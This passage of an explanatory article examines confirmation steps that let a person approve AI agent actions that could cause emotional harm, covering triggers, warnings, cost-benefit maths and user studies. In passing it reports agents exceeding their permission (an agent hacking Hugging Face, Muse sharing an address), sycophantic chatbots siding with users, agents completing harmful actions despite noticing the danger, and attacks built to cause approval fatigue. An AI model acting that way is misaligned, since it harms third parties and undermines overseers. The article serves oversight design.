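# Requiring a responsible person's confirmation before an AI acts on tasks that affect emotional wellbeing

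## What it means for an AI to ask a responsible person first

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages or deleting files, as well as answering questions. Some of those actions can hurt people emotionally, so some designers make the agent warn of the possible harm and wait for approval from a person with the authority to decide. This borrows from other fields, where clinicians approve text that software has drafted for patients and programmers approve the commands of coding agents. Much of the evidence on whether such approval works comes from those fields, where reviewers mostly look for factual errors or destructive commands, so it may not apply to a message to a friend.

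### Emotional wellbeing and the tasks that affect it

Psychologists have no single agreed definition of wellbeing. The review *Brain imaging studies of emotional well-being* treats emotional wellbeing as a separate domain of positive functioning, so a person can be free of anxiety and low mood and still have little of it. In 2021 the US National Institutes of Health funded six research networks, partly to agree on a definition. The resulting definition appears in *Defining EWB*, a web page from M3EWB, a research network at the University of Connecticut. It describes emotional wellbeing as a composite of "how positive an individual feels generally and about life overall". This covers both the emotional quality of ordinary days and a person's judgments about life satisfaction, meaning and the ability to pursue goals. The network calls the definition a working draft and expects to change it.

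Even in draft form, the definition rules out treating sadness as proof that someone's wellbeing has fallen. Ending a draining friendship hurts, for example, but a month later both people may be better off. An AI that treated all sadness as harm would stop actions it should allow.

*Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) defines an affective harm broadly, as any effect an AI system has on how a person feels or functions emotionally that leaves them psychologically worse off, makes their feelings less their own, weakens their control over those feelings, or gets in the way of their acting as themselves. The effect counts whether or not the person recognises it as harmful. This is a problem for any scheme that relies on asking, because people cannot refuse a harm they do not see. The definition also covers effects on third parties who never used the system.

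A wellbeing-affecting task is one whose result could noticeably improve or harm the emotional state of the user or someone else. The result matters more than the topic. Mint's *AI in your WhatsApp* describes a consultant in Bengaluru who asked an assistant on WhatsApp to book a courier. The AI called the delivery worker every minute, keeping him from his work, until he begged the consultant to make it stop. Few designers would list booking a courier as an emotionally risky task. Someone has to decide how strong an effect must be to count as "noticeable", and whether the worker's experience qualifies depends on that decision.

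Ifländer and colleagues stress that many affective harms build up over weeks or months, through exchanges none of which looks wrong by itself. Checking single actions does not catch these harms.

### From the request to the sent message

Suppose an adult has quarrelled with a close friend and, still upset at 2 a.m., tells an AI agent to send the friend a message ending the friendship. The agent has access to the messaging account and could send it in seconds.

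The software must first recognise that a task needs confirmation. The rule or detector that decides this, called the trigger, might cover every message that breaks off a relationship, or only angry ones sent late at night. If the trigger misses a message, the software sends it without confirmation.

If a check flags a message as risky, the agent warns the user. It might say that the friend could read the message before morning and that an apology will not unsend it. The agent then shows the text and the recipient and asks the user whether to send it. The warning and the request will often share a screen, but one can fail even when the other is done well. A user may get a good warning next to a button that is too easy to press, or a careful request with no reason given for it.

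In a confirmation step, the AI stops, gives a warning, and waits for a person to approve, change or refuse the action before anything takes effect. Designers also have to choose a default, which is what the AI does if nobody answers. If a user asks an AI to draft a message ending a friendship and falls asleep before confirming it, the default determines whether the message is sent, and the user has probably never seen that setting.

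If the user approves the message, the agent sends it as written. If the user changes it, perhaps to a line about needing some time apart, the agent sends the new version. If the user refuses, the agent stops.

The responsible person is whoever has the authority to approve the action: a user, a parent, a caregiver, a clinician or a company reviewer. That person need not be well rested or have good judgment. In the 2 a.m. case, the user is the responsible person and also the one who asked for the message, so the same person makes the impulsive request and checks it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, observe that agents which ask their users for approval blur the distinction between user and overseer. The friend may bear much of the harm but has no say in the approval.

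The AI may also have swayed the user before the warning appears. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) includes a mock conversation in which a simulated client complains about a friend with bipolar disorder. The coaching chatbot agrees that the friend is behaving badly, suggests some distance and finally endorses the break. An automated evaluator rated the chatbot's responses unacceptable on three counts, including sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user. Clinicians reviewing the live coaching tool also found it siding with clients against other people. Ifländer and colleagues cite research in which sycophantic systems left people more certain that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict. A two-line warning may not be enough to counteract an hour of such conversation before the confirmation step.

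Permission that a user grants while setting up an agent differs from approval of a particular act just before it happens. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, describes a man who let Muse, Meta's personal agent, handle a listing on Facebook Marketplace. By his account, Muse negotiated a price, gave the buyer his home address and arranged a pickup, and he did not realise that anyone was coming. Meta was investigating, and it remained unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or acted on an authorisation it already held. In the second case, he had formally agreed to the visit but still did not expect it.

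### Arrangements that resemble confirmation

Products often combine a confirmation step with other safeguards, and people use the terms for them loosely. Each arrangement would handle the 2 a.m. message differently.

| Arrangement | What the agent does | Who can stop the message before the friend reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Holds the message, warns, and sends only on approval | The user |
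| Refusal | Declines to send it | Nobody needs to, unless the user sends it by hand |
| Warning without a stop | Shows a notice and carries on | The user, if quick enough |
| Review after the event | Sends it and keeps a record for a reviewer | Nobody |
| Alerting a third party | Notifies a chosen contact that the user may be in danger | Possibly the contact, if they reach the user in time |

When an AI refuses a task, the company that wrote the rule makes the decision instead of the user. That may be right for a request to harass someone. It is harder to defend when an adult wants to end a friendship, which people are entitled to do for any reason or none. Asking for confirmation leaves the decision with the user and adds a pause before the AI acts.

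A warning that doesn't pause the AI leaves even more to the user. *Safety Nudges* (2026) describes notices that alert chatbot users to risks during a conversation. Its classifier labels whether the problem lies with the user or the assistant, and rates the danger high if the content could materially threaten wellbeing, safety, privacy or security. Such a notice can work well in a conversation, where the user can read it and ignore the bad advice. It works less well with an agent, which may finish the task before the user finishes reading the notice.

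Review after the event is common in health care. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) compares several systems, including Mo, a chatbot from the company Alan Health. A physician must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes. Staff monitor all responses from Therabot, a mental-health chatbot, and contact the patient after an inappropriate one. Both arrangements are demanding, but a review that comes after the patient has read the reply can only correct it. That may be enough for a factual error, but it doesn't prevent the distress a hurtful reply causes.

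ChatGPT's opt-in Trusted Contact feature, which NPR has reported on, alerts a person the user has chosen if the chatbot detects a serious safety risk. The contact learns that the user may be in danger but is not asked to approve the chatbot's actions.

### In the loop and on the loop

In a second case, a clinician makes the decision instead. Between appointments, a therapy client tells a chatbot that she has stopped answering her sister's calls and feels calmer as a result. The chatbot drafts a reply congratulating her. The draft goes to a clinician, who can approve, rewrite or discard it before the client sees it.

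In this human-in-the-loop design, a person must approve each covered output or action before it takes effect. The clinician might know that the sister is the client's main support and rewrite the reply as a question. Meanwhile, the client waits, possibly until the next working day.

In a human-on-the-loop design, the system acts by itself while people watch, handle flagged cases and can step in. The congratulations would reach the client at once. Scult and colleagues run a service of this kind at Grow Therapy, a US company whose AI coach supports therapy clients between sessions. Two language models process every client message in parallel. One writes the coach's reply, and the other checks for signs such as suicidal thoughts, psychotic symptoms or violence from a partner. If the second model finds nothing serious, the client receives the reply without a clinician reading it first. If it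 finds serious danger, the software pauses the conversation, displays a crisis line and notifies the client's therapist, who decides whether to restore access but does not approve individual replies. Afterwards, another model scores every conversation, and clinicians read a selection weighted towards safety events and low scores. The message about the sister contains no crisis, so a clinician might read the reply long after it was sent, or never.

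Scult and colleagues argue that the in-the-loop design cannot handle the volume of conversations. Their coach had held 352,649 of them. Reading them all, at an assumed five minutes each, would take more than 29,000 hours, and approving every reply before it went out would deprive clients of the quick answers that made the tool useful. They add that people are poor at watching for rare errors, a safety problem that would remain even if clinicians' time were free. Three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy, which has a commercial interest in the cheaper design, so there is reason to look for independent evidence before accepting that it is also safer.

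Some proposed designs mix automatic replies with human involvement. *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025) proposes that a support chatbot answer users by itself when their stress is low, that a moderator review replies when stress is moderate, and that a professional take over when stress is high. Only the moderator's review would resemble a confirmation step.

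Papers use "human-in-the-loop" in different ways. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* applies it to services in which clinicians review transcripts and a physician must review any prescription. Under the strict meaning, the prescription review qualifies, but the transcript review may not. Mitchell and colleagues use the term even more broadly, for people who give feedback or label data. The practical test is whether someone could have stopped the AI's output before it reached the person it might hurt.

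The two cases also differ in ways that limit how far findings about one apply to the other. The clinician has training and professional duties, and is not involved in the quarrel with the sister. The 2 a.m. user lacks that distance, but knows the friend, the history and what the message is meant to say. Evidence that clinicians catch bad drafts would not show that upset people catch their own bad decisions.

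### Why the question is pressing

Many people already turn to chatbots when they are distressed. Using OpenAI's data, NPR estimates that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT. Scult and colleagues cite evidence that almost half of people with mental health conditions have used a chatbot for psychological support.

Such systems can now act on what they hear. OpenAI released its personal agents, called dots, on 29 September 2026. According to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*, Meta had launched Muse less than a month earlier and already had millions of downloads, and Google's Gemini Spark was competing for the same users. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes the product as "always-on agents built to handle everything", but it also has a section on reviewing and approving actions, so OpenAI accepts that some actions need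 a person's approval. CBS News also reports that an OpenAI safety executive said in the same week that the company was holding back a newer model because it did not reliably stay within its scope and authorisation.

Human approval has had two purposes from the start, and it can achieve one without the other. Mitchell and colleagues trace the human in the loop partly to aviation, where the person's task is to prevent unintended harm, and partly to autonomous weapons, where it is to authorise consequential actions. Tapping "approve" always authorises the action, but whether it prevents harm depends on what the person noticed and thought about. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an overseer's presence does not make oversight reliable, because people who approve many requests stop paying attention (approval fatigue) and tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong (automation bias).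 Suppose the user in the first case reads the warning, taps the button and goes to bed. The log will show the same warning, approval and time whether the user weighed the friendship for ten minutes or tapped the button to make the box go away, so nobody can tell from the log whether the approval did anything to prevent harm.

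## Deciding which tasks need confirmation

An agent should request confirmation only for tasks where a pause is worth the interruption. Asking before every message would soon cause approval fatigue, but if the agent asked only before threats, it would have sent the 2 a.m. message at once. Designers can base the trigger on the task's topic, the size of the possible consequence, whether the action is reversible, who it will affect, or the requesting user's state.

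### What a trigger can look at

A list of topics is the easiest trigger to write and audit. The European Union's AI Act partly uses such a list. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems, and that a system can be high-risk because its maker intends it for one of eight areas, which include the administration of justice and access to education. Personal relationships are not among the eight. The Act also classifies a whole system by its intended use, so it offers no way to distinguish a cruel message from a birthday greeting sent by the same agent. The EU has delayed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

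A company could write a more detailed list that includes messages ending a relationship. That would stop the 2 a.m. message, but it might also stop a cheerful note telling a tennis partner to find someone else for Thursdays. It would also let through the repeated calls to the delivery worker in Bengaluru.

The size of a consequence is a good basis for requiring confirmation when there is a unit to measure it in. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, gives several examples with sums of money. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* recounts one in which a user lets an agent pay a supplier's recurring invoices without asking as long as they stay under $5,000. In another, the agent has to propose a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit before it books a business trip to London, and it may not exceed them even if doing so would serve the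 user. Hurt feelings have no comparable unit. The software would have to estimate the hurt from the text and whatever information it has about the friendship, and "I need some space" can be routine between some friends and devastating between others.

Reversibility is easier to judge, at least for files and payments. If someone can restore a deleted folder, the harm lasts only until they notice the mistake. Unsending a message removes it from the recipient's phone, but the recipient may already have read it. Waiting can be irreversible too. If an agent holds an apology to a dying relative until morning, the relative may die before receiving it.

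Whether a task needs confirmation can also depend on who it affects. Users can accept risks to themselves, but other people affected by the task haven't agreed to any. Almost every message affects someone else, though, so this test alone would require confirmation almost constantly. In some cases the agent can also protect the other person without asking. Clubic describes an example in which ChatGPT writes a birthday invitation for a group that includes Leo, who has recently stopped drinking. The model proposes ramen and mini-golf and doesn't mention his sobriety. Asking the user would add nothing, because the harmless invitation works just as well.

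The user's present state matters most in the 2 a.m. case. Software can either infer anger from the wording and the hour or follow a rule that the user set when calm. Clubic gives the example of a user who has asked ChatGPT to stop him from ordering sweets on impulse. When he later asks for a chocolate fondant, ChatGPT asks once and places the order if he confirms the exception. It doesn't ask when he wants cupcakes for his child's class. A user could set the same kind of rule for messages to a particular friend after midnight. The software then wouldn't have to rely on signs of anger, which are poor evidence of a bad decision because some people leave a harmful friendship only when they are angry enough.

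| Trigger | The 2 a.m. message | The repeated calls to the delivery worker |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Stops it if the list includes ending a relationship | Misses them, since few lists would include booking a courier |
| Size of consequence | Stops it if the software judges the friendship important | Misses them, since each call is trivial |
| Reversibility | Stops it, since the friend cannot unread it | Probably misses them, since a call looks harmless |
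| Who is affected | Stops it, along with almost every other message | Stops them, along with almost every other call |
| User's present state | Stops it if the software detects anger or the user set a rule | Misses them, since nothing suggests the consultant was upset |

### Combining the tests

The only test that stops both is too broad to use alone, which is a reason to combine several tests. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, recommends a combination in its companion report on AI agents. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) argue there that people cannot approve every step as agents carry out longer chains of actions, so people should decide at points chosen according to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. At those points, a designer can require approval beforehand, have someone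 watch live, send actions for review in batches, or use another AI system to help check them.

Bengio and colleagues also cite a framework from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority that names four triggers: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, outlier behaviour and user-defined boundaries. Outlier behaviour is a useful addition because software can compare an action with a record instead of judging feelings. If the user has written to this friend twice a day for ten years, a message ending the friendship is an outlier whatever its tone. This trigger would miss a harm that has become routine, such as a nightly message that belittles a partner.

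Products have mostly used coarser rules. Bengio and colleagues describe three tiers in Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent that worked through a web browser. It asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, worked on sensitive sites such as email only while the user actively supervised it, and declined some high-risk tasks. The supervision rule depended on the site, so an email about a dentist's appointment would get the same supervision as one ending a friendship. Microsoft has argued for a narrower rule that sends only higher-impact or uncertain actions to a human reviewer.

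Another part of the Singapore principle is less suited to emotional harm. Bengio and colleagues recommend relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable, which makes sense when the danger is that the agent will get the task wrong. With the 2 a.m. message, the danger comes from the request itself. An agent that has sent a thousand messages exactly as its user wrote them will send that one exactly as written too, so its record of accuracy is no evidence about whether the request is harmful. A better basis for relaxing the rule would be how often the user later regretted what the agent had sent, though few companies would find that easy to measure.

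### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI published a new version of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the document now has five underlying values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes an example from the document that is close to the 2 a.m. case, in which a user might on reflection regret sending an angry email. The model may bring up overlooked consequences and help the user think, but it may not treat "its prediction of what the user might eventually decide" as a decision already made. Mowshowitz also reports that the model should check when it expects the person might not endorse the request on reflection.

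The new passage goes further than the older rule, in which OpenAI (2025) told its models to work out which actions depended on assumptions about the user's intent and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. That rule guards against misunderstanding, but the 2 a.m. user's request is clear, since they named the friend and said what to send. Under the new passage, expected regret can still be a reason to check.

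The new version is less clear about how firmly it requires a stop. The passage on the angry email applies "when appropriate" and sets no threshold. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, describes a related rule for using memory and other context, under which the model should state its assumption or ask when something is unclear, sensitive or costly, instead of deciding silently. Under that rule, an agent can state its assumption and carry on without waiting for approval. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, also expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects, so the general presumption is that they proceed with the task.

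Users can also weaken the rule. *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (Infobae, 2026) reports that the control of side effects is now a user-level principle, with clearer guidance on authorisation. Mowshowitz notes that users can explicitly override user-level principles, and that this one used to be root-level, which only OpenAI can set. He regrets the change, though he reports that when he consulted an AI model, its answer was that the change made no practical difference. If a request to confirm rests on a user-level principle, a user who is tired of such requests can tell the agent to stop making them. Respect for autonomy supports allowing this, but the people most likely to skip confirmation, such as someone who wants a message sent immediately at 2 a.m., are the ones it was meant to protect.

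Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. Two of the examples on asking support this criticism. An agent that may pay invoices automatically must stop if the supplier's bank details change, which is a familiar sign of fraud. An agent applying security rules from a company wiki must ask before following an instruction there to turn off two-factor authentication and give outsiders administrator rights. Hardly anyone would disagree with either answer. Thoughtful people do disagree about whether an agent should interrupt an adult who wants to end a friendship, and the example of the angry email does not settle the question.

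Anthropic also trains its Claude models on a written set of principles, called a constitution. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* compares OpenAI's revision to it. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic acknowledges that waiting for a person can take a lot of time on a long task. It asks Claude to look for ways to reduce the delay, such as posing a question while it continues to work, or making its choices clear and reversible. It also asks Claude to be especially cautious before potentially destructive actions, because that is when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay. The same trade-off could apply to a message that would destroy a friendship as well as a command that would destroy a database, but Claude has to recognise that the message is destructive.

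Anthropic's usage policy, which binds the companies that build on Claude, lists topics that require human review. Under the version that took effect in September 2025, a qualified professional must review certain consumer-facing outputs before they reach anyone or become final. The healthcare entry includes therapy and mental health but exempts general wellness advice on subjects such as stress and sleep. If the service counts as therapy, a clinician would have to review the chatbot's draft congratulating the therapy client on avoiding her sister. The same words from a wellness app might need no review, and the list does not cover the 2 a.m. message.

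### When asking is worth its cost

None of these rules specifies how likely or how bad a harm must be before the agent should stop. A result about a simpler problem gives a way to work this out. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) considers a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose its action and let a person decide. The robot does not know the action's value to that person, U, which is positive if the action helps and negative if it harms.

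If the robot acts, it can expect the average of U, written E[U]. If it switches itself off, it gets 0. Suppose it defers to a person who knows U and allows the action only when U is positive. The result is then U in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones, which averages E[max(U, 0)]. In every single case max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0, so deferring can never do worse on average than the better of the other two options. The gain from deferring is

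E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

Asking for confirmation gains nothing when the robot is already certain whether the action is good or bad. It can make the outcome worse when the person makes mistakes, because they may block good actions and allow harmful ones. Asking is therefore useful to the extent that the robot is unsure and the person knows better.

Suppose, using invented numbers in arbitrary units, that sending the 2 a.m. message has an 85% chance of doing some good, worth +10, and a 15% chance of destroying a friendship the user wanted to keep, worth −40. Sending it without asking has an expected value of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 40 = 2.5. A perfect reviewer would approve all the good messages and stop all the harmful ones, raising the expected value to 8.5. A reviewer who approves all the good messages but catches only a third of the harmful ones lets through two thirds of the expected harm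 of 6, so the expected value is 8.5 − 4 = 4.5.

Asking for confirmation interrupts people, delays messages and wears down attention. The analysis so far has left out these effects, as the original game does. Subtracting 3 from the payoff for each request changes the results.

| Who checks the message | Average value before the cost of asking | Average value after a cost of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2.5 | 2.5, since the agent doesn't ask |
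| A reviewer who catches a third of harms | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| A reviewer who catches half | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| A reviewer who catches all | 8.5 | 5.5 |

Asking is now worthwhile only if the reviewer catches more than half of the harmful messages. More generally, if sending without asking is worthwhile on average and the reviewer approves all the good messages, the catch rate must exceed the burden of asking divided by the expected harm (the chance of harm times its size). Here that ratio is 3 ÷ 6. Reviewers also refuse some good messages. Refusing a tenth of them loses 0.85 on average and raises the required catch rate to about 64%.

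In the formula, reversibility reduces the size of the harm. If the user could repair the damage with a phone call, so that the harm from a bad outcome was 10 instead of 40, the expected harm would fall to 1.5. Asking loses 3, so it would not be worthwhile even with a perfect reviewer. The user's present state changes the chance of harm. Suppose an hour of furious typing raises the chance of disaster from 15% to 40%. Sending without asking now loses 10 on average, so the agent would do better to do nothing. Asking is better than doing nothing only if the reviewer catches more than about 81% of harmful messages. A more dangerous request needs a better reviewer, but a furious user is probably a worse reviewer than usual. It may be better to wait until morning, or to ask somebody else, than to ask the same person immediately.

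The burden of a request and the catch rate also depend on how often the agent asks. Suppose a user who receives few requests would catch 70% of harmful messages. Asking about the 2 a.m. message is then worth 1.2 more than sending it unchecked. If the company adds twenty trivial triggers and the user's catch rate falls to 45%, asking becomes 0.3 worse than sending the message unchecked. Each new trigger therefore makes other requests less useful, including ones the designer wasn't thinking about when adding it.

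The off-switch game fits the 2 a.m. case badly in two respects. The person in the game knows what the action is worth, but the upset user may not, and has already asked for it once. Asking for confirmation helps only if it shows the user something new or gives a first impulse time to weaken. Its value therefore depends mostly on how often real reviewers catch harm, which is an empirical question. The game also counts only the value to one person. If ending the friendship is good for the user and terrible for the friend, a perfectly rational user approves it, and this counts as a success in the model. A designer who wants the friend's distress to count has to add it to U, and must then explain why an agent should weigh it against the wishes of its own user.

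### Why rare harms produce so many false alarms

The calculation assumes that the software correctly identifies the messages that carry a 15% risk. But when serious harm is rare, most alerts from even an accurate detector are false alarms.

In another invented example, 1,000 of one million conversations (0.1%) involve a serious risk. The detector has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of the serious cases, and a specificity of 99%, meaning that it passes 99% of the harmless ones. It finds 900 serious cases and misses 100. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless conversations, producing 9,990 false alarms. Only 900 of the 10,890 flagged conversations (8.3%) are serious, so about eleven of every twelve confirmation requests interrupt someone unnecessarily. Grow Therapy's coaching service has had false alarms from clients who described symptoms of panic.

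Making the detector more sensitive barely helps. At 99% sensitivity, the serious share of flags rises only to 9%. Raising specificity helps far more because so many conversations are harmless. At 99.9% specificity, false alarms drop to 999 and the serious share rises to 47%. Combining triggers can have a similar effect. If a simple rule about the hour and the recipient picked out 50,000 conversations that contained all 1,000 serious ones, the original detector would raise 490 false alarms among them, and 65% of its flags would be serious. No real rule would keep every serious case, so checking fewer conversations reduces interruptions but misses more harm.

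The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what the detector looks for. Using the earlier figures of 3 for each request and 40 for each harm, the 10,890 requests impose a total burden of 32,670, and a perfect reviewer would prevent harm totaling 36,000. Asking is therefore worthwhile only if the reviewer catches at least about 91% of the harm. If each serious case instead counts as 400, as a suicide attempt surely would on any scale where a lost friendship counts as 40, a catch rate just above 9% is enough. A company can therefore justify a crisis detector that is usually wrong, but this doesn't justify the same error rate in a regret detector.

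Attackers can also exploit frequent alarms. Bengio and colleagues cite work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks meant to cause approval fatigue, or to show reviewers a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action. A scammer who gained influence over someone's agent could hide one damaging message among dozens of dull requests.

### Whether models ask when they should

A rule about when to ask for confirmation protects people only if the model follows it. OpenAI says its deployed models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and CNA reports that the company is exploring new training methods to fix this.

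Bengio and colleagues report that when Anthropic measured how its agents behave in real use, the agents checked in with users more often as tasks became more complex. Experienced users approved more actions automatically than new ones did, but they also interrupted the agent more often. These findings are encouraging for long programming jobs but less so for emotional harm, because complexity is a poor guide to it. Sending one text message is about the simplest task an agent can perform, yet it can hurt someone. The frequency of check-ins also doesn't show whether they came at the right moments. Bengio and colleagues cite a further finding from Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's testing. Greater autonomy made casual oversight harder and gave users an incentive to provide less of it.

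A direct test would need a set of tasks that people had already sorted by whether they call for confirmation. Testers could then count how often a model failed to ask for confirmation when it should have and how often it asked needlessly. Sorting bank transfers is fairly easy, but people would disagree about how to sort messages between friends, so a model's score would partly depend on whose view of friendship the testers had adopted.

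Agents sometimes fail at the more basic task of staying within their permission. CNA links the new Model Spec to the scrutiny that followed OpenAI's disclosure that an autonomous agent had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. According to CBS News, the newer model that OpenAI was holding back had a related fault. Neither case involved messages that might upset someone, but an agent that misjudges where its permission ends will not know when to ask for confirmation.

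One remedy is to take the decision away from the model. Bengio and colleagues cite Singapore's advice that critical safeguards such as kill switches should run on a separate layer that the agent cannot tamper with, and the trigger for confirmation could run there too. Ordinary code on that layer can detect when a message is about to be sent and to whom, and hold it regardless of the model's confidence, but it can't tell whether the words will hurt someone. To catch hurtful messages, the designer needs either a second model to check the text, which brings back the false alarms, or a rule so broad that it also stops many harmless messages.

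## What the warning says and what happens while the AI waits

Once a trigger has stopped a message, the person asked to confirm it has little to go on except the request on the screen. A usable request shows the exact action, who it may hurt and how, whether anyone can undo it, and a gentler alternative. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook for people who build agents, recommends a similar screen with a plain-language summary, a colour for how easily the user could reverse the action, the agent's reason for the action, and buttons to approve, reject or modify it. The list doesn't include who might be hurt, which matters far more for a message to a friend than for the handbook's own example, an email with a report attached.

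### A poor request and a better one

In the 2 a.m. case, call the friend Alex. A company could meet a rule that requires a warning with this:

> This action may affect emotional wellbeing. Continue? Yes / No

The user already knows that ending a friendship is emotional. The same words would fit a birthday greeting, so after a few of these requests the user has no reason to read the next one. A better request would be:

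> Your message to Alex hasn't been sent yet: "I'm done with you. Don't ever contact me again." Alex may take this as the end of the friendship and not answer if you write again. You can't take it back once Alex has read it. You could send this instead: "I'm too angry to talk tonight. I'll write tomorrow." You can keep your message as a draft, edit it, or send it as written. If you don't choose, it stays in your drafts.

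The warning describes only what could plausibly follow. The software can't know that "Alex will be devastated", and a user who knows Alex better would have good reason to ignore the rest of a warning that said so. The alternative is a complete message because someone furious at 2 a.m. is unlikely to compose a kind one. Alex may take "I'll write tomorrow" as a promise the user never meant to make, so the AI should send that message only if the user chooses it.

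If the agent has seen in earlier messages that Alex's father died on Tuesday, the request should include that too, because it is probably the fact most likely to change the user's mind.

Agents don't reliably mention such facts. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 600 office tasks in which the danger to a third party appears only when the agent combines facts from different screens. In one, a colleague asks for a spa session for a woman named Mei. One page shows that she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C, and another shows that the tub runs at 40 °C. General-purpose agents built on models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi completed the harmful action in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs, depending on the model and its settings. They had nearly always opened the page with the decisive fact, and they flagged the danger when the researchers asked them about the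 same pages. In more than 80% of its harmful runs, one DeepSeek model noted the conflict in its reasoning, then confirmed the action anyway. When the user's instruction included one sentence stating the danger, these agents completed the harmful action in 1.1% to 22.0% of runs.

Claude and GPT models carried out the harm in at most 3.6% of runs, though several of them also left much of the harmless work undone. Most of the dangers were medical or physical, so the rates don't measure how often an agent would overlook a bereavement. Since the agents recognised the danger when someone asked, the software could make the agent answer "who could this hurt, and how?" before it releases a message, and copy the answer into the request. Zhou and colleagues did not test this.

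### Experiments with approval screens

Programmers have been getting uninformative approval requests from coding agents for several years. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that had damaged, deleted or leaked files, or had a flaw that could let them do so. Inadequate user review was a cause in 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a report could have both causes). For example, a prompt might show a short command that runs a setup script without showing what the script would do to the user's files. The researchers conclude that excessive, uninformative prompts "drive users to always allow".

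That is plausible, but the reports are weak evidence for it. They come mostly from people who had suffered damage or found a flaw, so we can't tell from them how many users with better prompts would also have approved everything. The reports also all concerned files rather than emotional harm.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) is more informative because it tested the screens themselves. Eighty volunteers recruited through social media, 20 for each of four screens, each approved or denied 12 requests, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user has told an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor report.csv, and an ordinary prompt does not reveal that the file contains raw invoice rows.

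| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts as the log, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

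The last screen combined the relevant facts into one statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would give those rows to the auditor. It linked this statement to the supporting events so that a reviewer could check it. Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts, and the further gain from organising them is uncertain. The statistically adjusted estimate of that gain was 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen. Real users would also meet far fewer unsafe requests than these volunteers, and would probably be less alert.

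This experiment did not concern emotional harm either. Its reviewers could compare each action with a written restriction, but the 2 a.m. user usually hasn't written one. If the user did set a rule about late-night messages while calm, the request could quote it. The death of Alex's father is comparable to the raw invoice rows, because the message looks much worse once someone connects it with that death. By analogy, one sentence stating the connection should help more than a link to the whole conversation.

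A clear description often isn't enough to make people refuse an action they never asked for. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated agent through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Each prompt described the action in ordinary words, with the data, recipient or amount. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40% of the seven extra ones. They were most willing to let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight (88%) and least willing to let it post publicly that the user was travelling (21%). About a third let it read private messages. The 40% is not an error rate, since some people may have been glad of the phone call.

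A second group in Yan's study could set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and, when prompted, approved 67% of the extra actions. The two groups are hard to compare, because the later recruits all joined this one and its members saw prompts only where they had chosen "ask". Still, someone writing a rule about late-night messages would probably choose "ask" too, and so would still be making the decision while angry at 2 a.m.

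### Asking the sender to reconsider

The closest test of the 2 a.m. request was a field experiment on Twitter. Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021), in *Reconsidering Tweets*, randomly divided 219,052 users into two equal groups for six weeks. When a user in one group tried to send a reply that a classifier rated as probably offensive, Twitter held the reply, displayed its text and asked whether the user wanted to review it. The user could edit it, delete it or send it as written. The other group saw no prompt.

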